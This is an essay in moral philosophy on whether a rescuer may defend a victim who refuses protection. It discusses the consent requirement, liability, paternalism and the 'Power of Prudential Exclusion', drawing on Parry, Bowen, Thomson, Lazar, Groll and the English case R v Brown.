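# Whether a defender may override a victim's refusal of protection

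## The question and the ideas it rests on

Third-party defence means harming an attacker to protect someone else. Strict pacifists aside, philosophers and lawyers broadly agree that a person may use force, even lethal force, against someone who is unjustly trying to kill her, and that a passer-by may often do the same on her behalf. Philosophers have written much more about self-defence than about defending others. But defending others raises a problem that self-defence does not, because the victim may not want help. She may be a pacifist, she may think that giving in is the better choice, or the attacker may be her son. A rescuer who goes ahead anyway protects her from a wrong but overrides her refusal.

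Jonathan Parry's *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017) gives the problem its simplest form in a case called Elevator 1. A man is riding in a lift when an attacker who hates him and wants him dead begins to saw through the cable. A passer-by with a sniper rifle can save the man by shooting the attacker. The man refuses because he is deeply committed to non-violence. He knows what is going on, he is not irrational, and nobody is coercing him. The question is whether the passer-by may still shoot.

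Parry reports that many think she may not, though the people he cites are other philosophers, not the general public. The case is useful mainly because it has few other complications. The attacker has no excuse, the shot endangers nobody but him, and only one person is in the lift, so if shooting is wrong, it must be because of the refusal.

### Why the rescuer could normally shoot

Suppose first that the man in the lift shouts for help. People ordinarily have a right not to be killed, so the rescuer needs to explain why the attacker's right does not rule out killing him. The usual answer is that the attacker is liable. Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, uses "liable" to mean that inflicting a harm on a person would neither violate his rights nor wrong him. A person normally becomes liable by posing an unjust threat to someone else.

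Philosophers disagree about how much fault makes a person liable to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), in its revision of September 2026, illustrates the dispute with a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control and will kill a pedestrian. Some theorists hold that she is liable because she knowingly did something risky. Others deny it because she did nothing blameworthy. A man who saws through a lift cable out of hatred is liable on either view, so Parry sets the dispute aside.

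Even when an attacker is liable to harm, the necessity requirement limits a defender to roughly the least harmful means that would work. The limit is rough because many theorists give harm to the attacker less weight than harm to the innocent. Joseph and Pummer (2023), in *Rescue and Necessity*, imagine a victim who can stop an attack with a large grenade, which would blow off the attacker's arms and legs, or a small one, which would blow off only his left arm. The victim could use the large grenade if it were the only effective means, but he may not use it when the small one is available. Similarly, if a shouted warning would make the man drop his saw, the rescuer must shout.

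Proportionality is a separate limit, which requires the good that defence achieves to be large enough to justify the harm it does. A defender can fail this test even when no gentler means exists. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman is about to slap a guest for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and the guest, whose only defence is a flamethrower, has to put up with the slap. McMahan, whose work shapes much of this field, divided the requirement in two. Narrow proportionality limits how much people who are liable to some harm may be made to suffer. Wide proportionality concerns harm to people who are not liable at all, such as a bystander whom the defender's bullet would hit after passing through the attacker.

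The limit on harm to attackers is much higher than the limit on harm to bystanders. Most people think that one innocent person may kill several gang members who are trying to murder her, but almost nobody thinks that she may kill several bystanders to escape.

Harm to a bystander therefore needs a lesser-evil justification, which holds that the defender may infringe an innocent person's rights because doing so prevents much greater harm. In the standard example, an engineer can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman. If she may divert it, the workman still has his right not to be killed, which is why the gain has to be large and why many think someone owes compensation for his death. This justification doesn't cover shooting the man with the saw, since that would take one life to save one, so the case for shooting him has to begin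 from his liability.

All of these ideas concern what a defender may do to the attacker or to bystanders, while paternalism concerns what she does to the person she is helping. The longer draft of *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* describes its central cases as interference with someone against her will and for her own good.

The rescuer in the lift case can act paternalistically without touching the victim or anything he owns. The draft illustrates this with a story about Tony, a nutrition expert who knows that chocolate is shortening his life and has decided that it is worth it. Out of concern for him, Sally buys up all the chocolate in town. She has every right to buy chocolate, and Tony would have had no complaint if she had wanted it for herself. But she still interferes, for his own good, with a choice that was his to make, and a rescuer can do the same to a victim by shooting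 someone else.

### Thomson's claim that the two permissions go together

In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson explains defensive killing in a way that seems to leave no room for a victim's refusal. She starts with a case in which a driver who has long hated you is chasing you across a meadow in a truck. You cannot outrun him, but you have an anti-tank gun.

Thomson argues that you have a right that the driver not kill you. He will kill you unless you kill him, and he would violate that right by doing so. She concludes that in these circumstances he has no right that you not kill him, so you may fire. She thinks the argument also applies to a driver who is not at fault because a villain has drugged him into temporary madness. He too would violate your right by running you down, however good his excuse.

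This reasoning applies to anyone who defends the victim, including the victim. As Bowen notes, Thomson traces the permission to an "entirely impersonal fact", namely that the driver will otherwise violate the victim's right, and anybody can act on an impersonal fact. Thomson therefore also claims that the permission to kill in self-defence goes together with a third party's permission to kill in the victim's defence, a claim that both Parry and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discuss. If the claim holds without exception, third-party defence needs no separate theory, because a rescuer may do to the attacker whatever the victim may do.

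In its strongest form, the claim needs at least one qualification, because the victim and the rescuer may have different means of stopping the attack. *Necessity and Other-Defence*, a paper on how necessity works when several people could stop the same attack, makes this point. It argues that the rescuer's permission rests on the victim's right not to be harmed, not on the victim's own permission to fight back. Both permissions come from the same right, but each also depends on what its holder can do. If the victim could stop the attacker only by killing him, but the rescuer could do it by wounding him, then the rescuer may not kill. Thomson could accept this, since it would mean only that two people in the same position have the same permission.

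A refusal would weaken her claim more. Suppose the pacifist in the lift has the rifle and a clear shot. He is permitted to fire, even though his principles will stop him. Now suppose the rescuer outside has the rifle instead, with the same target and the same seconds left on the cable. If the man's refusal binds her, she is not permitted to fire, although he was and neither the threat nor the means have changed.

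Parry and Bowen both hold that the victim's refusal leaves the attacker as liable as he was before. If the rescuer shot him, he would have no complaint, but the man she saved would. Bowen writes that a rescuer who ignores a competent refusal wrongs the victim, while Parry writes, more cautiously, that she may wrong him.

People usually regard self-defence as optional, but many think there is a duty to defend an innocent person against a culpable attacker, at least when the rescuer can do so without sacrificing too much. If a victim's refusal has the force its proponents claim, a few words from inside the lift could turn a shot the rescuer was obliged to take into one she is forbidden to take.

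### Two wordings of the consent requirement

The rule that would separate the two permissions is known among philosophers as the consent requirement. Parry begins with its usual wording, which says that third-party defence is morally justified only if the victim consents.

That wording cannot be right. Suppose the man in the lift is unconscious, so he has not consented and cannot. Under the rule, the rescuer would have to lower her rifle and let him die, although he has said nothing against being saved and, for all she knows, would be grateful. Parry therefore rewrites the rule so that third-party defence is morally justified only if the victim does not *validly refuse* it. Under this version, the rescuer may shoot to save the unconscious man, who has refused nothing, but not to save the pacifist, who has refused.

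Emergency medicine works in roughly this way. Doctors may give an unconscious patient urgent care without wronging her, provided she has not left instructions against it. This condition matters for defence too, because a person who said clearly last week that nobody was to use violence on his behalf does not withdraw that refusal by falling asleep.

In the second wording, "validly" means that the refusal has moral force because the person who makes it is competent, informed and free enough from pressure. Some philosophers would add conditions on the person's reasons, and would give no force to a refusal that was immoral or silly. Parry points out that limiting the requirement to valid refusals makes it easier to accept than it looks. Someone convinced that the rescuer should shoot in Elevator 1 can still accept the requirement and say that the refusal in that case is not valid. She need only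 grant that there are some choices about a person's own life that others may not interfere with for that person's own good, and that refusing to be defended is sometimes one of them.

Bowen reaches nearly the same conclusion by keeping the word "consents" and adding an exception for people who cannot competently give or refuse consent. The rescuer may then act without asking if, for example, she expects to prevent a serious harm to the victim and has no evidence that he would have refused. The two formulations give the same result for the sleeper and the pacifist. They seem to differ over a victim who is awake and competent, hears the rescuer's offer, and says nothing. Parry's second wording lets her shoot because he has not refused. Bowen's wording forbids it unless silence can count as consent. The difference could matter a good deal in an emergency, and Parry's version looks safer for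 a victim who may be too frightened to speak.

Bowen also separates a weak requirement from a strong one. The weak version applies only when the defence itself would put the victim at risk. In his example, an attacker will almost certainly paralyse a woman from the waist down unless a rescuer shoots him. The shot carries a 5 per cent chance that she will lose the use of an arm, and she refuses. Shooting would expose her to a risk she has declined, and the objection to that hardly depends on a special theory of defence. The strong version also covers defence that poses no danger to the victim. Only the strong version covers Elevator 1, since the bullet goes nowhere near the man in the lift. Bowen favours the strong version as the fuller account, though his later argument about war requires only the weak one.

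### Who accepts the requirement, and what pulls against it

Most philosophers who have written about a single victim accept some version of the requirement. Parry lists Cécile Fabre, Christopher Finlay, Jeff McMahan and Victor Tadros as supporters, and he and Bowen support it too. McMahan finds the verdict in cases like Elevator 1 "intuitively obvious".

The draft of *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* offers three variants for readers who do not find it intuitive that a defender must respect the victim's refusal. The requirement should seem more plausible in these cases. In the first, the attacker wrongly believes that the man in the lift is about to murder several innocent people, and is not fully to blame for the mistake. In the second, the attacker is the victim's own child, and the victim does not want his child killed for his sake. In the third, which does not involve the lift,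 the attacker means to lock the victim in a basement for six months, and only shooting the attacker will prevent it. These cases make the refusal easier to respect, but two of them do so partly by weakening the case for shooting on other grounds, since one attacker has a partial excuse and another threatens something less than death. The original case is a harder and cleaner test because the attacker intends murder and has no excuse.

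The main dissenter is Seth Lazar, who denies that victims have a general power to veto their own defence, because he thinks the value of a person's life gives everyone a reason to protect it. He allows that something like the consent requirement may hold in a limited range of cases. In *Authorization and The Morality of War*, he also counts it as a moral drawback when people fight a war without authorisation from the community they claim to fight for.

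The disagreement rests on two considerations that nearly everyone accepts separately. The first is a person's authority over his own life. The life hanging from the cable is the pacifist's, and Fabre's idea, which Parry takes up, is that the pacifist alone gets to decide whether and how anyone defends it. Others likewise have to let competent adults refuse treatment that would save their lives.

The second is the importance of preventing grave harm. If the rescuer walks on, an innocent man dies and his murderer succeeds, when she could have stopped it while sacrificing almost nothing. The refusal doesn't make the sawing any less of a murder, because the man has turned down her help without agreeing to be killed.

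## Refusing help, giving in, and consenting to the attack

The man in the lift has spoken only to the rescuer. Telling her not to shoot does not give the attacker permission to kill him, so he keeps his right not to be killed and the attacker stays liable.

Two other things that victims do can be mistaken for refusing help. One is giving in. A woman hands her wallet to a man with a knife because fighting him looks worse than losing the money. He still robs her, and he remains liable to proportionate force. The other is consenting to the harm itself, as a boxer does. A footnote in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* explains that the boxer waives his right not to be hit by his opponent, so the opponent does not wrong him by hitting him, and a spectator may not hurt the opponent to protect him.

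The word "consent" can therefore mislead, because it can mean accepting defense, as in the consent requirement, or accepting being hit, as a boxer does. Someone who hears a woman shout "leave him alone" while a man is beating her cannot tell from the words whether she is refusing help, giving in or consenting to the attack. The man might be liable to less defensive harm than before only if she is consenting to the attack.

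### Attackers whom a victim may want to spare

In Parry's three variants, the victim refuses help but keeps his right not to be attacked. The attacker is partly excused in one, is the victim's own child in another, and in the third means only to kidnap the victim and hold him in a basement for six months. Parry assumes that all three attackers are liable to lethal force, so the rescuer could shoot if the victim asked her to. A reader who thinks nobody may kill to prevent a six-month kidnapping will agree that the rescuer should not shoot in the third case, but her reason will have nothing to do with the victim's refusal.

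If the assumption holds, the refusal makes the difference in each case, and it seems stronger than in the original for a different reason each time. A liable attacker's life still counts for something, and it seems to count for more when he sincerely believes he is saving several innocent people. A pacifist who refuses to have such an attacker killed is sparing someone who has made a terrible mistake, rather than someone who simply wants the pacifist dead.

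The kidnapping case is different because the victim has less to lose. He will probably be alive in six months, so a rescuer who wrongly respects his refusal makes a smaller mistake than one who lets a victim die.

The case of the child is the most informative of the three. The attacker has no excuse, hates the victim, and intends to kill him. The main changes are the victim's relationship to the attacker and the reason for refusing. The father understands his own interests but puts his child's life ahead of them. Parry describes a similar choice. Benny volunteers for a medical study that will shorten his life by a year and help to cure a disease he does not have, and Sally locks him in his house to make him miss it. She cannot claim to know better than Benny what is good for him, since they agree that the study is bad for him. A rescuer who shoots the child interferes in the same way, and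 she also kills the person for whose sake the father was willing to die.

Someone who would respect the father's refusal but not the pacifist's needs to explain why love for a child should count but not a deep objection to violence. She could say that killing the child would ruin the father's life, so the rescue would hardly benefit him. But many people would respect his refusal even if they expected him to recover.

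Parry has a fallback argument for readers who are persuaded only by the variants. Partly excused attackers are common in war, where many soldiers on the unjust side are young, ignorant or acting under duress. The family case is harder to apply to war, although oppressors and oppressed in the same country often have other ties.

### Giving in to an invader

In war, the kidnapper's counterpart is an invader who wants territory or political control and will kill only if people resist. Philosophers call this a bloodless invasion. A population that lays down its arms has submitted to the invader but has not consented to annexation, and his soldiers still violate its rights when they march in.

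Submission changes what defence would achieve. If nobody resists, the invader kills nobody, so an outside army would be protecting land and political freedom rather than lives. It could not count deaths provoked by its own intervention as deaths it had prevented. This makes wide proportionality hard to satisfy, because civilians would die in a war they had tried to avoid.

On the other hand, the invader is threatening lives, even if he would rather not take them. A robber who says "your money or your life" is more than a thief, and it would be odd if offering his victim a choice made him liable to less force. The invader's readiness to kill seems relevant to how much force defenders may use against him, but it does not give them any more licence to endanger the people who have submitted.

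Giving in also differs from a pacifist's refusal because it depends on the odds. The woman with the knife at her throat gives up her wallet because she expects to lose a fight, and she may be delighted to see a police officer come round the corner. A rescuer should not treat her surrender as a refusal of help. If she does wave the officer away, it will often be because she thinks a rescue would get her killed. Even Bowen's weak version of the consent requirement covers that refusal, since the defence itself would put her at risk. An officer who has a way to stop the robber safely has good reason to tell her so, if there is time, because she may change her mind. The pacifist would not, however good the shot. (The robber may also be frightening her into saying no, which bears on whether her refusal is valid.)

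### When the victim has waived her right

A general version of Parry's remark about boxing needs the principle that a person becomes liable to defensive harm through an action only if the action would wrong somebody. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) calls this the Wrong Restriction and finds it in the work of Thomson, Jonathan Quong and Helen Frowe. Bowen and Goodrich think it is false, and propose instead that a person becomes liable through an action only if the action would be impermissible, all things considered.

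Bowen and Goodrich's favourite example, which does not involve consent, is Alma's choice between conserving and depleting resources. Depletion would make life slightly better for a century and much worse several centuries later, though still worth living. Her choice affects who will be born. The people in the worse future would not have existed if she had conserved, so it is hard to say that she has wronged them. Yet if depletion is impermissible, as Bowen and Goodrich assume, it seems that someone could use a little force to stop Alma without wronging her.

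They argue that this would be more than a lesser-evil justification, because nobody would owe Alma compensation afterwards. And if the depletion could be stopped by inflicting the same harm on either Alma or Bea, who has done nothing, Alma should be the one harmed. A lesser-evil justification alone would give no reason to harm Alma rather than Bea.

Their second example is a victim who has waived his right. A man who used to suffer from migraines consents to being killed as a side effect of sparing a stranger ten hours of migraine, though he would otherwise have had a good life. Bowen and Goodrich think that his consent is valid, so the killer wrongs nobody. But they think the killer still acts impermissibly, because ten hours of pain is a poor reason to end a life of such value. A third party may therefore impose some harm on the killer to stop him without wronging him, though not lethal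 harm.

Bowen and Goodrich respond to the obvious objection that nobody can validly consent to die for so little. In their example, a trolley will paralyse one person unless someone diverts it towards a bystander, whom it will kill, and the bystander agrees to the diversion. They think diverting the trolley does not wrong her, and she is no better informed and no freer than the man with the migraines. A critic could say that preventing paralysis is a serious reason to die and preventing a headache is not. Bowen and Goodrich reply that both people are agreeing to an outcome that is worse overall, and that it is unclear why the validity of their consent should depend on how much worse the outcome is.

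Bowen and Goodrich also argue that if the man's consent were invalid, the killer would be about to violate the man's right to life, which normally makes a person liable to lethal force. They find it implausible that the third party may shoot this killer, so they conclude that the consent must be valid. This argument will persuade only those who share their intuition. Someone who thinks that the third party may shoot can reverse the argument and conclude that the consent was invalid.

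Another objection is that the killer may not be very culpable, since he might have checked that the man was of sound mind and given him time to reconsider. The killer's low culpability could explain why the third party may not shoot him even if the consent is invalid. Bowen and Goodrich reply that making liability depend on culpability would exempt everyone who threatens others under duress or through blameless ignorance. Alternatively, the man may have a further right that he cannot waive, such as a right to have the value of his life respected. Bowen and Goodrich ask why he could waive one of these rights but not the other, and why diverting the trolley would not violate the right that he cannot waive.

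The dispute does not affect an ordinary boxing match. If the match is permissible, neither boxer is liable to anything, and Parry's verdict stands. But if two men have agreed to a duel over an insult, and a passer-by knocks the pistol from one man's hand and breaks his finger, the Wrong Restriction implies that the passer-by wrongs the duellist, since the duellist was not about to wrong anyone. That is hard to believe, and Bowen and Goodrich have the better view here, because a waiver can reduce what an attacker is liable to without eliminating it.

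On their view, the duellist with the broken finger has no complaint, but this does not settle whether the passer-by should step in. The other man may have a complaint if he told everyone to stay away, because he has both waived his right and refused help. Their view also does not affect the man in the lift, whose attacker acts impermissibly *and* threatens to wrong him. But one of their premises could count against him, namely that a person can give up his claims on others but cannot cancel the reasons that the value of his life gives others. Lazar relies on much the same idea when he denies that victims have a general veto.

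### Consent to serious injury in English law

English courts have set a surprisingly low limit on the harm a person can legally consent to. The leading case, *R v. Brown* (1993), concerned a group of men who had filmed their sadomasochistic encounters. The police discovered the encounters while investigating something else. None of the men who were hurt had complained or suffered permanent injury, and they had code words for stopping if the pain became too much. After the trial judge ruled that consent was no defence, the defendants pleaded guilty to assault causing actual bodily harm, and some also to wounding. Five appealed, and the House of Lords upheld their convictions by three to two.

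Lord Jauncey, one of the majority, set the limit at actual bodily harm, which means any injury more than "transient and trifling". Consent is a defence to less serious harm, but it is a defence to actual bodily harm or worse only within recognised exceptions, which include surgery, boxing, tattooing and ear-piercing. A boxer can therefore consent to a blow that might cause brain damage, although a masochist cannot consent to a cut. These rules do not easily yield a general principle about how much harm a person can consent to.

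The majority relied heavily on the public interest, fearing infection and escalating violence. Lord Templeman thought that society should protect itself against a cult of violence. He also doubted whether some of the consent was genuine, because some recipients were young and the evidence showed that the men had used drink and drugs to obtain consent. Lord Mustill, who dissented, objected to treating the case as one about violence, since nobody had acted aggressively or protested.

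Section 71 of the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021* put into statute the rule that consent to actual bodily harm or more serious harm is no defence if the purpose was sexual gratification. It makes an exception for some cases in which a person knowingly risks a sexually transmitted infection. The section does not change the law on other kinds of consent, and the UK Government describes it as a restatement of the existing common law.

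Consent to grave harm may still have moral force. In *R v. Coney*, an 1882 prize-fight case that the House of Lords later discussed at length, Mr Justice Hawkins said that a man who consents can lose his own right to sue but cannot stop the Crown from prosecuting. On that reasoning, consent may remove the injured man's complaint, but the fight remains unlawful because of its effects on everyone else. Bowen and Goodrich similarly describe the killer they discuss as someone who wrongs nobody but still acts impermissibly.

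The pacifist might still be entitled to refuse rescue even if nobody could validly consent to being killed. English law distinguishes refusing help from consenting to be killed. A doctor must respect a competent patient's refusal of life-saving treatment, but she commits murder if she kills him at his request. German lawyers disagree about whether a victim can refuse to have her life defended.

### Whether a victim has a duty to resist

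Some philosophers think people owe it to themselves not to put up with mistreatment. The classic source is Thomas Hill's *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). Its best-known character is a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career, and treats her own friendships and wishes as insignificant beside his. She believes this is a woman's proper role. Hill objects that she fails to understand that she has the same moral rights as her husband, or fails to value them; he does not object to her generosity. He argues, following Kant, that respect for morality includes respect for one's own place in it, so servility is a moral failing even if it hurts nobody else.

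The argument has some force against a victim who turns a rescuer away because she mistakenly believes that her husband is entitled to beat her. She can hardly have waived a right that she does not know she has. But it has little force against the pacifist, who knows that the attacker has no right to cut the cable, or against the woman who hands over her wallet knowing that it is hers. Hill's duty is to recognise and value one's rights, and a person can do that without fighting for them or letting others fight.

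Philosophers have also long questioned whether duties to oneself can bind at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* describes Hillel Steiner's view that anyone owed an obligation has the power to waive it. On this view, a victim who owes it to herself to resist could release herself from that duty by deciding not to. Hill can avoid this problem by saying that the duty comes from respect for morality and is not owed to oneself.

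That would still not help the rescuer much, because a duty does not automatically permit others to enforce it. A man may owe it to himself to leave a job where his employer humiliates him every day, but his friends may not carry him out of the building. Force seems a particularly bad way to enforce a duty of self-respect. Shooting the husband would stop the beating, and there may be good reasons to stop it, but it would not teach his wife that her own wishes matter.

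## How a refusal can remove the justification for defence

If the pacifist's refusal leaves the man with the saw as liable as before, and the shot would save the pacifist without endangering him, it is hard to see why shooting would be wrong. *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* offers an explanation that begins with how liability helps to justify killing someone.

### Why liability is not enough

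Parry divides the justification for killing an attacker into two parts. The familiar part is the attacker's liability, which means that killing him would not wrong him. The other part is a reason to kill him, which liability alone does not provide. Similarly, if a man lets you smash his greenhouse, you won't wrong him by smashing it, but you still need a reason to do so.

Killing a liable person needs a very good reason, because that person's life still matters. Parry supports this with the necessity requirement, under which a victim who can escape a murderer by walking away, with almost no risk or effort, must do so, and a victim who can stop a gang by killing one member must not kill them all. Since Parry assumes that every member of the gang is liable, their rights can't explain this limit, and he concludes that their lives must still count for something.

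This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Bowen holds that nobody is liable to harm that serves no purpose, so a victim who kills the whole gang violates the rights of those whose deaths were unnecessary. But Bowen agrees with Parry's main point that liability removes a weighty reason against using force without supplying a reason to use it.

The other part of the justification is the reason to kill, and it is so obvious that people rarely mention it. Shooting the attacker will save the victim's life. With the two parts separated, the argument has four steps:

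1. Because the attacker is liable, shooting him would not wrong him, but his liability gives the rescuer no reason to shoot.
2. Her reason to shoot is the good that shooting would do the victim.
3. By validly refusing defence, the victim makes that good inadmissible, so the rescuer may not count it in favour of shooting.
4. Her remaining reasons are too weak to justify killing anyone.

If all four steps hold, the rescuer may not shoot. Anyone who thinks that preventing a murder could by itself justify the killing can challenge the last step, but the argument's unusual claim is that a victim can stop his own good from counting as a reason to defend him.

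Parry thinks that a rescuer who shoots the attacker for the pacifist's sake kills without a justification and also wrongs the pacifist, by using his good for a purpose he has forbidden. The first fault can occur without the second. Suppose she cares nothing for the pacifist and shoots because she has a grudge against the attacker. She isn't being paternalistic, since she isn't acting for the pacifist's good, but she still has no justification, because a grudge can't justify killing and the pacifist has ruled out any appeal to the benefit to him.

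### Authority over one's own good

Parry's third step requires an ability he calls the Power of Prudential Exclusion. He introduces it by comparison with property. A neighbour who takes your bicycle without asking wrongs you, even if she returns it with better brakes. Parry thinks that people have similar control over their own good. Others "use" a person's good when they justify an act by pointing out that it will benefit him. If he validly refuses the benefit, they may no longer justify the act in that way.

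Bowen gives the example of a man who has slipped on an icy pavement and is struggling to get up. A passer-by has a reason to help him, perhaps a strong one, but if he says no, she should stop counting that reason when deciding what to do.

Parry finds the same idea in accounts of paternalism that treat a competent adult as the authority on her own good. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, develops one such account through the case of a stroke patient who needs surgery for a feeding tube. The patient understands that the risk is small and the benefit large, but he refuses. A doctor might give his wishes great weight, consider them alongside everything else that affects his welfare, and tell him that she has decided against surgery because he does not want it. He could still fairly object that the decision was not hers to make.

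Groll says this doctor treats the patient's will as "substantially decisive", meaning that she gives his wish the most weight when she judges what is good for him. She should treat it as "structurally decisive", meaning that his refusal settles the matter and she no longer has to ask whether surgery would be good for him.

A second patient, Carl, needs the same operation and also refuses, but he is confused about where he is and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. His refusal still matters, since forcing surgery on him might do him more harm than good. But it counts only as one part of what is good for him, so whoever decides for him may weigh it against the benefits of the operation. A rescuer who told the pacifist that she had considered his principles carefully and found his life more important would be treating him like Carl.

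Groll also contrasts authority over action with authority over belief. An expert's assurance gives you no reason to believe a claim you know is false. But a demand from someone entitled to make it can give you a reason to comply even if you know complying will do no good. The pacifist may be wrong about violence, and even about whether his life is worth killing for, without losing his authority to refuse.

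This account draws on Joseph Raz's notion of an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum 2024) illustrates it with Raz's example of Ann, a banker who has to decide on an investment at the end of a long day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own judgement of the investment, although it has no bearing on whether the investment is sound. A refusal could similarly give the rescuer a reason not to act on the benefit to the victim, without reducing that benefit.

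As van Oosterum reads them, however, Groll thinks the doctor should not be *motivated* by the patient's good, while Parry thinks the patient's good cannot *justify* what the doctor does. A rule about motives doesn't apply to the rescuer with a grudge, because the pacifist's good isn't her motive. Parry's rule does apply to her, but it needs more argument, because it implies that a few words from one person can stop a good reason from justifying an act.

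Groll himself doubts that authority explains every case of wrongful paternalism. His counterexample is Eleanor, who owns a company and bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria purely for her employees' good, although they have unanimously told her not to. Many people would think she acts wrongly, but it is odd to say that her staff have authority over her menu. The power Parry describes may explain this case better. The employees could control whether Eleanor may use their health to justify changing the menu without controlling the menu itself. That would also explain why people would object less if she had banned trans fats to save money.

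Groll later proposed that a competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for his own good. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, argues that Groll has identified the wrong right. So even people who think that a paternalist violates something disagree about what it is.

### The same gas for two patients

Parry supports the power with a pair of hospital cases. In Medicine 1, Bob will die unless he breathes a gaseous medicine. It contains a substance his religion forbids, and he competently refuses it. The doctor pumps it into his room anyway, and Bob breathes it and lives.

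In Medicine 2, the man who needs the gas is Dave, in the bed next to Bob's. Without it, he will soon develop a lifelong debilitating condition, and he wants the treatment. The only way to treat him in time is to fill the whole ward with the gas. Bob, who has a slipped disc and can't move, objects on the same religious grounds. Parry stipulates that breathing the gas would be so bad for Bob that he has no duty to put up with it for Dave's sake. The doctor fills the ward, and both men breathe the gas.

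Parry thinks that the doctor clearly wrongs Bob in Medicine 1 but may well act permissibly in Medicine 2. If so, it is puzzling that the act that is harder to justify does more good. In both cases she forces the same gas on Bob despite the same objection, but in Medicine 1 this saves Bob's life, while in Medicine 2 it prevents Dave from being disabled. The Power of Prudential Exclusion would explain this, since it lets Bob stop the doctor from appealing to his own good but not to Dave's. Dave's good still counts, and may be large enough to provide a lesser-evil justification for infringing Bob's rights.

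A rival explanation is that the doctor intends Bob to breathe the gas in Medicine 1, whereas in Medicine 2 his breathing it is a side effect of treating Dave. Many philosophers find harmful side effects easier to justify than intended harms. A third case would separate the two explanations. Suppose that Dave has only a bad headache, that the gas would cure it, and that it would also cure Bob of a fatal illness for which he has refused treatment. Dave's headache is too minor to justify forcing the gas on Bob, so the doctor could justify releasing it only by also counting the benefit to Bob. It seems wrong for her to count that benefit, even though Bob would still breathe the gas as a side effect of Dave's treatment. Anyone who shares that reaction has a better reason to accept something like Parry's power than the original pair of cases provides.

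### Five grounds for the power

Explaining cases does not show why people would have this power. Parry sketches five grounds for it, which vary a good deal in strength, and does not claim to give a complete account.

One possible basis for the victim's veto is that nobody is as closely connected to a person's good as she is. Parry takes this idea from unpublished work by Seth Lazar, who argues that a person's interests partly make her who she is, and that her choices help to determine whether those interests count for or against an action. Lazar uses this to explain why people may sacrifice their own interests even when doing so causes more harm than good overall. But closeness seems a poor basis for a veto. A widower's grief is as close to him as anything could be, but if he tells his neighbours to go ahead with their party and they cancel it for his sake anyway, they have hardly wronged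 him.

Autonomy is a more natural ground. Parry says that the power helps people to live by their own values and protects them from control by others. Both matter, but neither clearly requires that a refusal exclude a benefit altogether. People could run their own lives fairly well if others gave their refusals great weight and overrode them only when the stakes were enormous. A rescuer might add that saving a pacifist's life preserves the pacifist's ability to make choices.

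Parry's third ground is that people have a claim not to be used for goals they do not share. This fits the lift case well, because the pacifist thinks that killing is wrong and the rescuer would make his survival the reason for a killing. But ordinary examples of using people involve their bodies or their labour. Unlike a surgeon who takes your kidney, a rescuer who cites your survival as her reason takes nothing from you. Parry says that it seems reasonable to extend the idea of use from a person's body to her good, but someone who doubts that a refusal can remove the justification for defence will deny this.

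The value of close relationships is the weakest ground for respecting the refusal in the lift case. If a person can decide who may act for her benefit, she can let friends or carers do so while keeping others at a distance, and Parry thinks that some kinds of intimacy depend on this. Perhaps they do, but friendship survives even though strangers often help each other without asking.

The strongest ground concerns moral status. Many philosophers object to treating people as containers of well-being, as if their well-being mattered but they did not. Rights against harm are part of the usual remedy, since they stop others from sacrificing one person whenever the total would rise. Parry argues that rights alone are not enough. Without a power to exclude his own good, Bob would have the same right against the gas in both hospital cases, and the doctor could weigh a benefit to Bob against that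 right just as she could weigh a benefit to Dave. It would make no deep difference that in one case the person who benefits is also the person who objects. That view does seem to miss something, but only that Bob's refusal should affect how the doctor counts benefits to him. She could account for his refusal by discounting those benefits heavily, while Parry's argument requires her to disregard them completely.

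van Oosterum makes a more general complaint, that an account of how useful a power would be does not show that anybody has it. This is fair against the grounds that appeal to autonomy and relationships. It has less force against the argument from moral status, which is about what people are owed rather than what would be good for them to have.

### When the defence puts the victim at risk

People who find the preceding argument too ambitious may prefer Bowen's weak version of the consent requirement, which applies only when the defence itself endangers the victim. In his example, Risky Other-Defense, shooting an attacker would save a woman from paralysis, but she refuses because the shot carries a 5 per cent risk to her arm. Bowen stipulates that the paralysis would be worse for her than the risk. The attacker has lost his right not to be shot, but by refusing, the woman keeps her right not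 to be exposed to that risk.

That right cannot be the whole explanation, because people may infringe rights to prevent much greater harm. In another of Bowen's cases, Collateral Damage, killing the attacker would save a woman from paralysis but would break a bystander's arm. Bowen stipulates that saving her would be important enough to justify this. If a rescuer may break a bystander's arm to save her, imposing a 5 per cent risk on her own arm would probably be acceptable too, provided that the rescuer could count the benefit to her. Bowen therefore says that a refusal in the risky case both keeps the woman's right in force and prevents the rescuer from counting that benefit. The weak requirement therefore also depends on excluding the victim's good, but only when the defence would endanger her.

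In Pacifism, the attacker again threatens paralysis, but the shot would not endanger the victim, who refuses because she is a committed pacifist. The weak version permits the rescuer to shoot. Bowen thinks this is wrong. The victim could complain afterwards that the rescuer justified a killing by appeal to her interests, when those interests were hers and she did not want them used that way. The woman in Risky Other-Defense could say the same, and could also complain about the danger to her arm. Bowen prefers the strong version because the weak one accounts only for the complaint about danger.

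Parry raises another difficulty for stopping at the weak version. Suppose a refusal has force only when the rescuer would infringe some other right of the victim, such as a right over his body or property. Then the rescuer may shoot the man sawing the cable with her own rifle, but not if she has to borrow the pacifist's rifle or scratch his arm to save him. It is hard to believe that a borrowed rifle or a scratch could matter so much when a killing is at stake. A proponent of the weak version could reply that such trivial infringements don't count, but would then have to explain how large a risk must be before the victim's consent matters, and why a risk of that size makes the benefit to the victim inadmissible when a smaller one does not.

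### Lazar's objection that the life keeps its value

Lazar, the main opponent of the victim's veto, calls the value of a life "agent-neutral" because it gives reasons to everyone, not only to the person living it and those who love him. The pacifist's refusal does not make his life less valuable, so on Lazar's view anyone who can save it may do so. Lazar allows exceptions only where the rescuer's justification depends on her own relationship to the victim, which excludes the passer-by with the rifle because she is a stranger.

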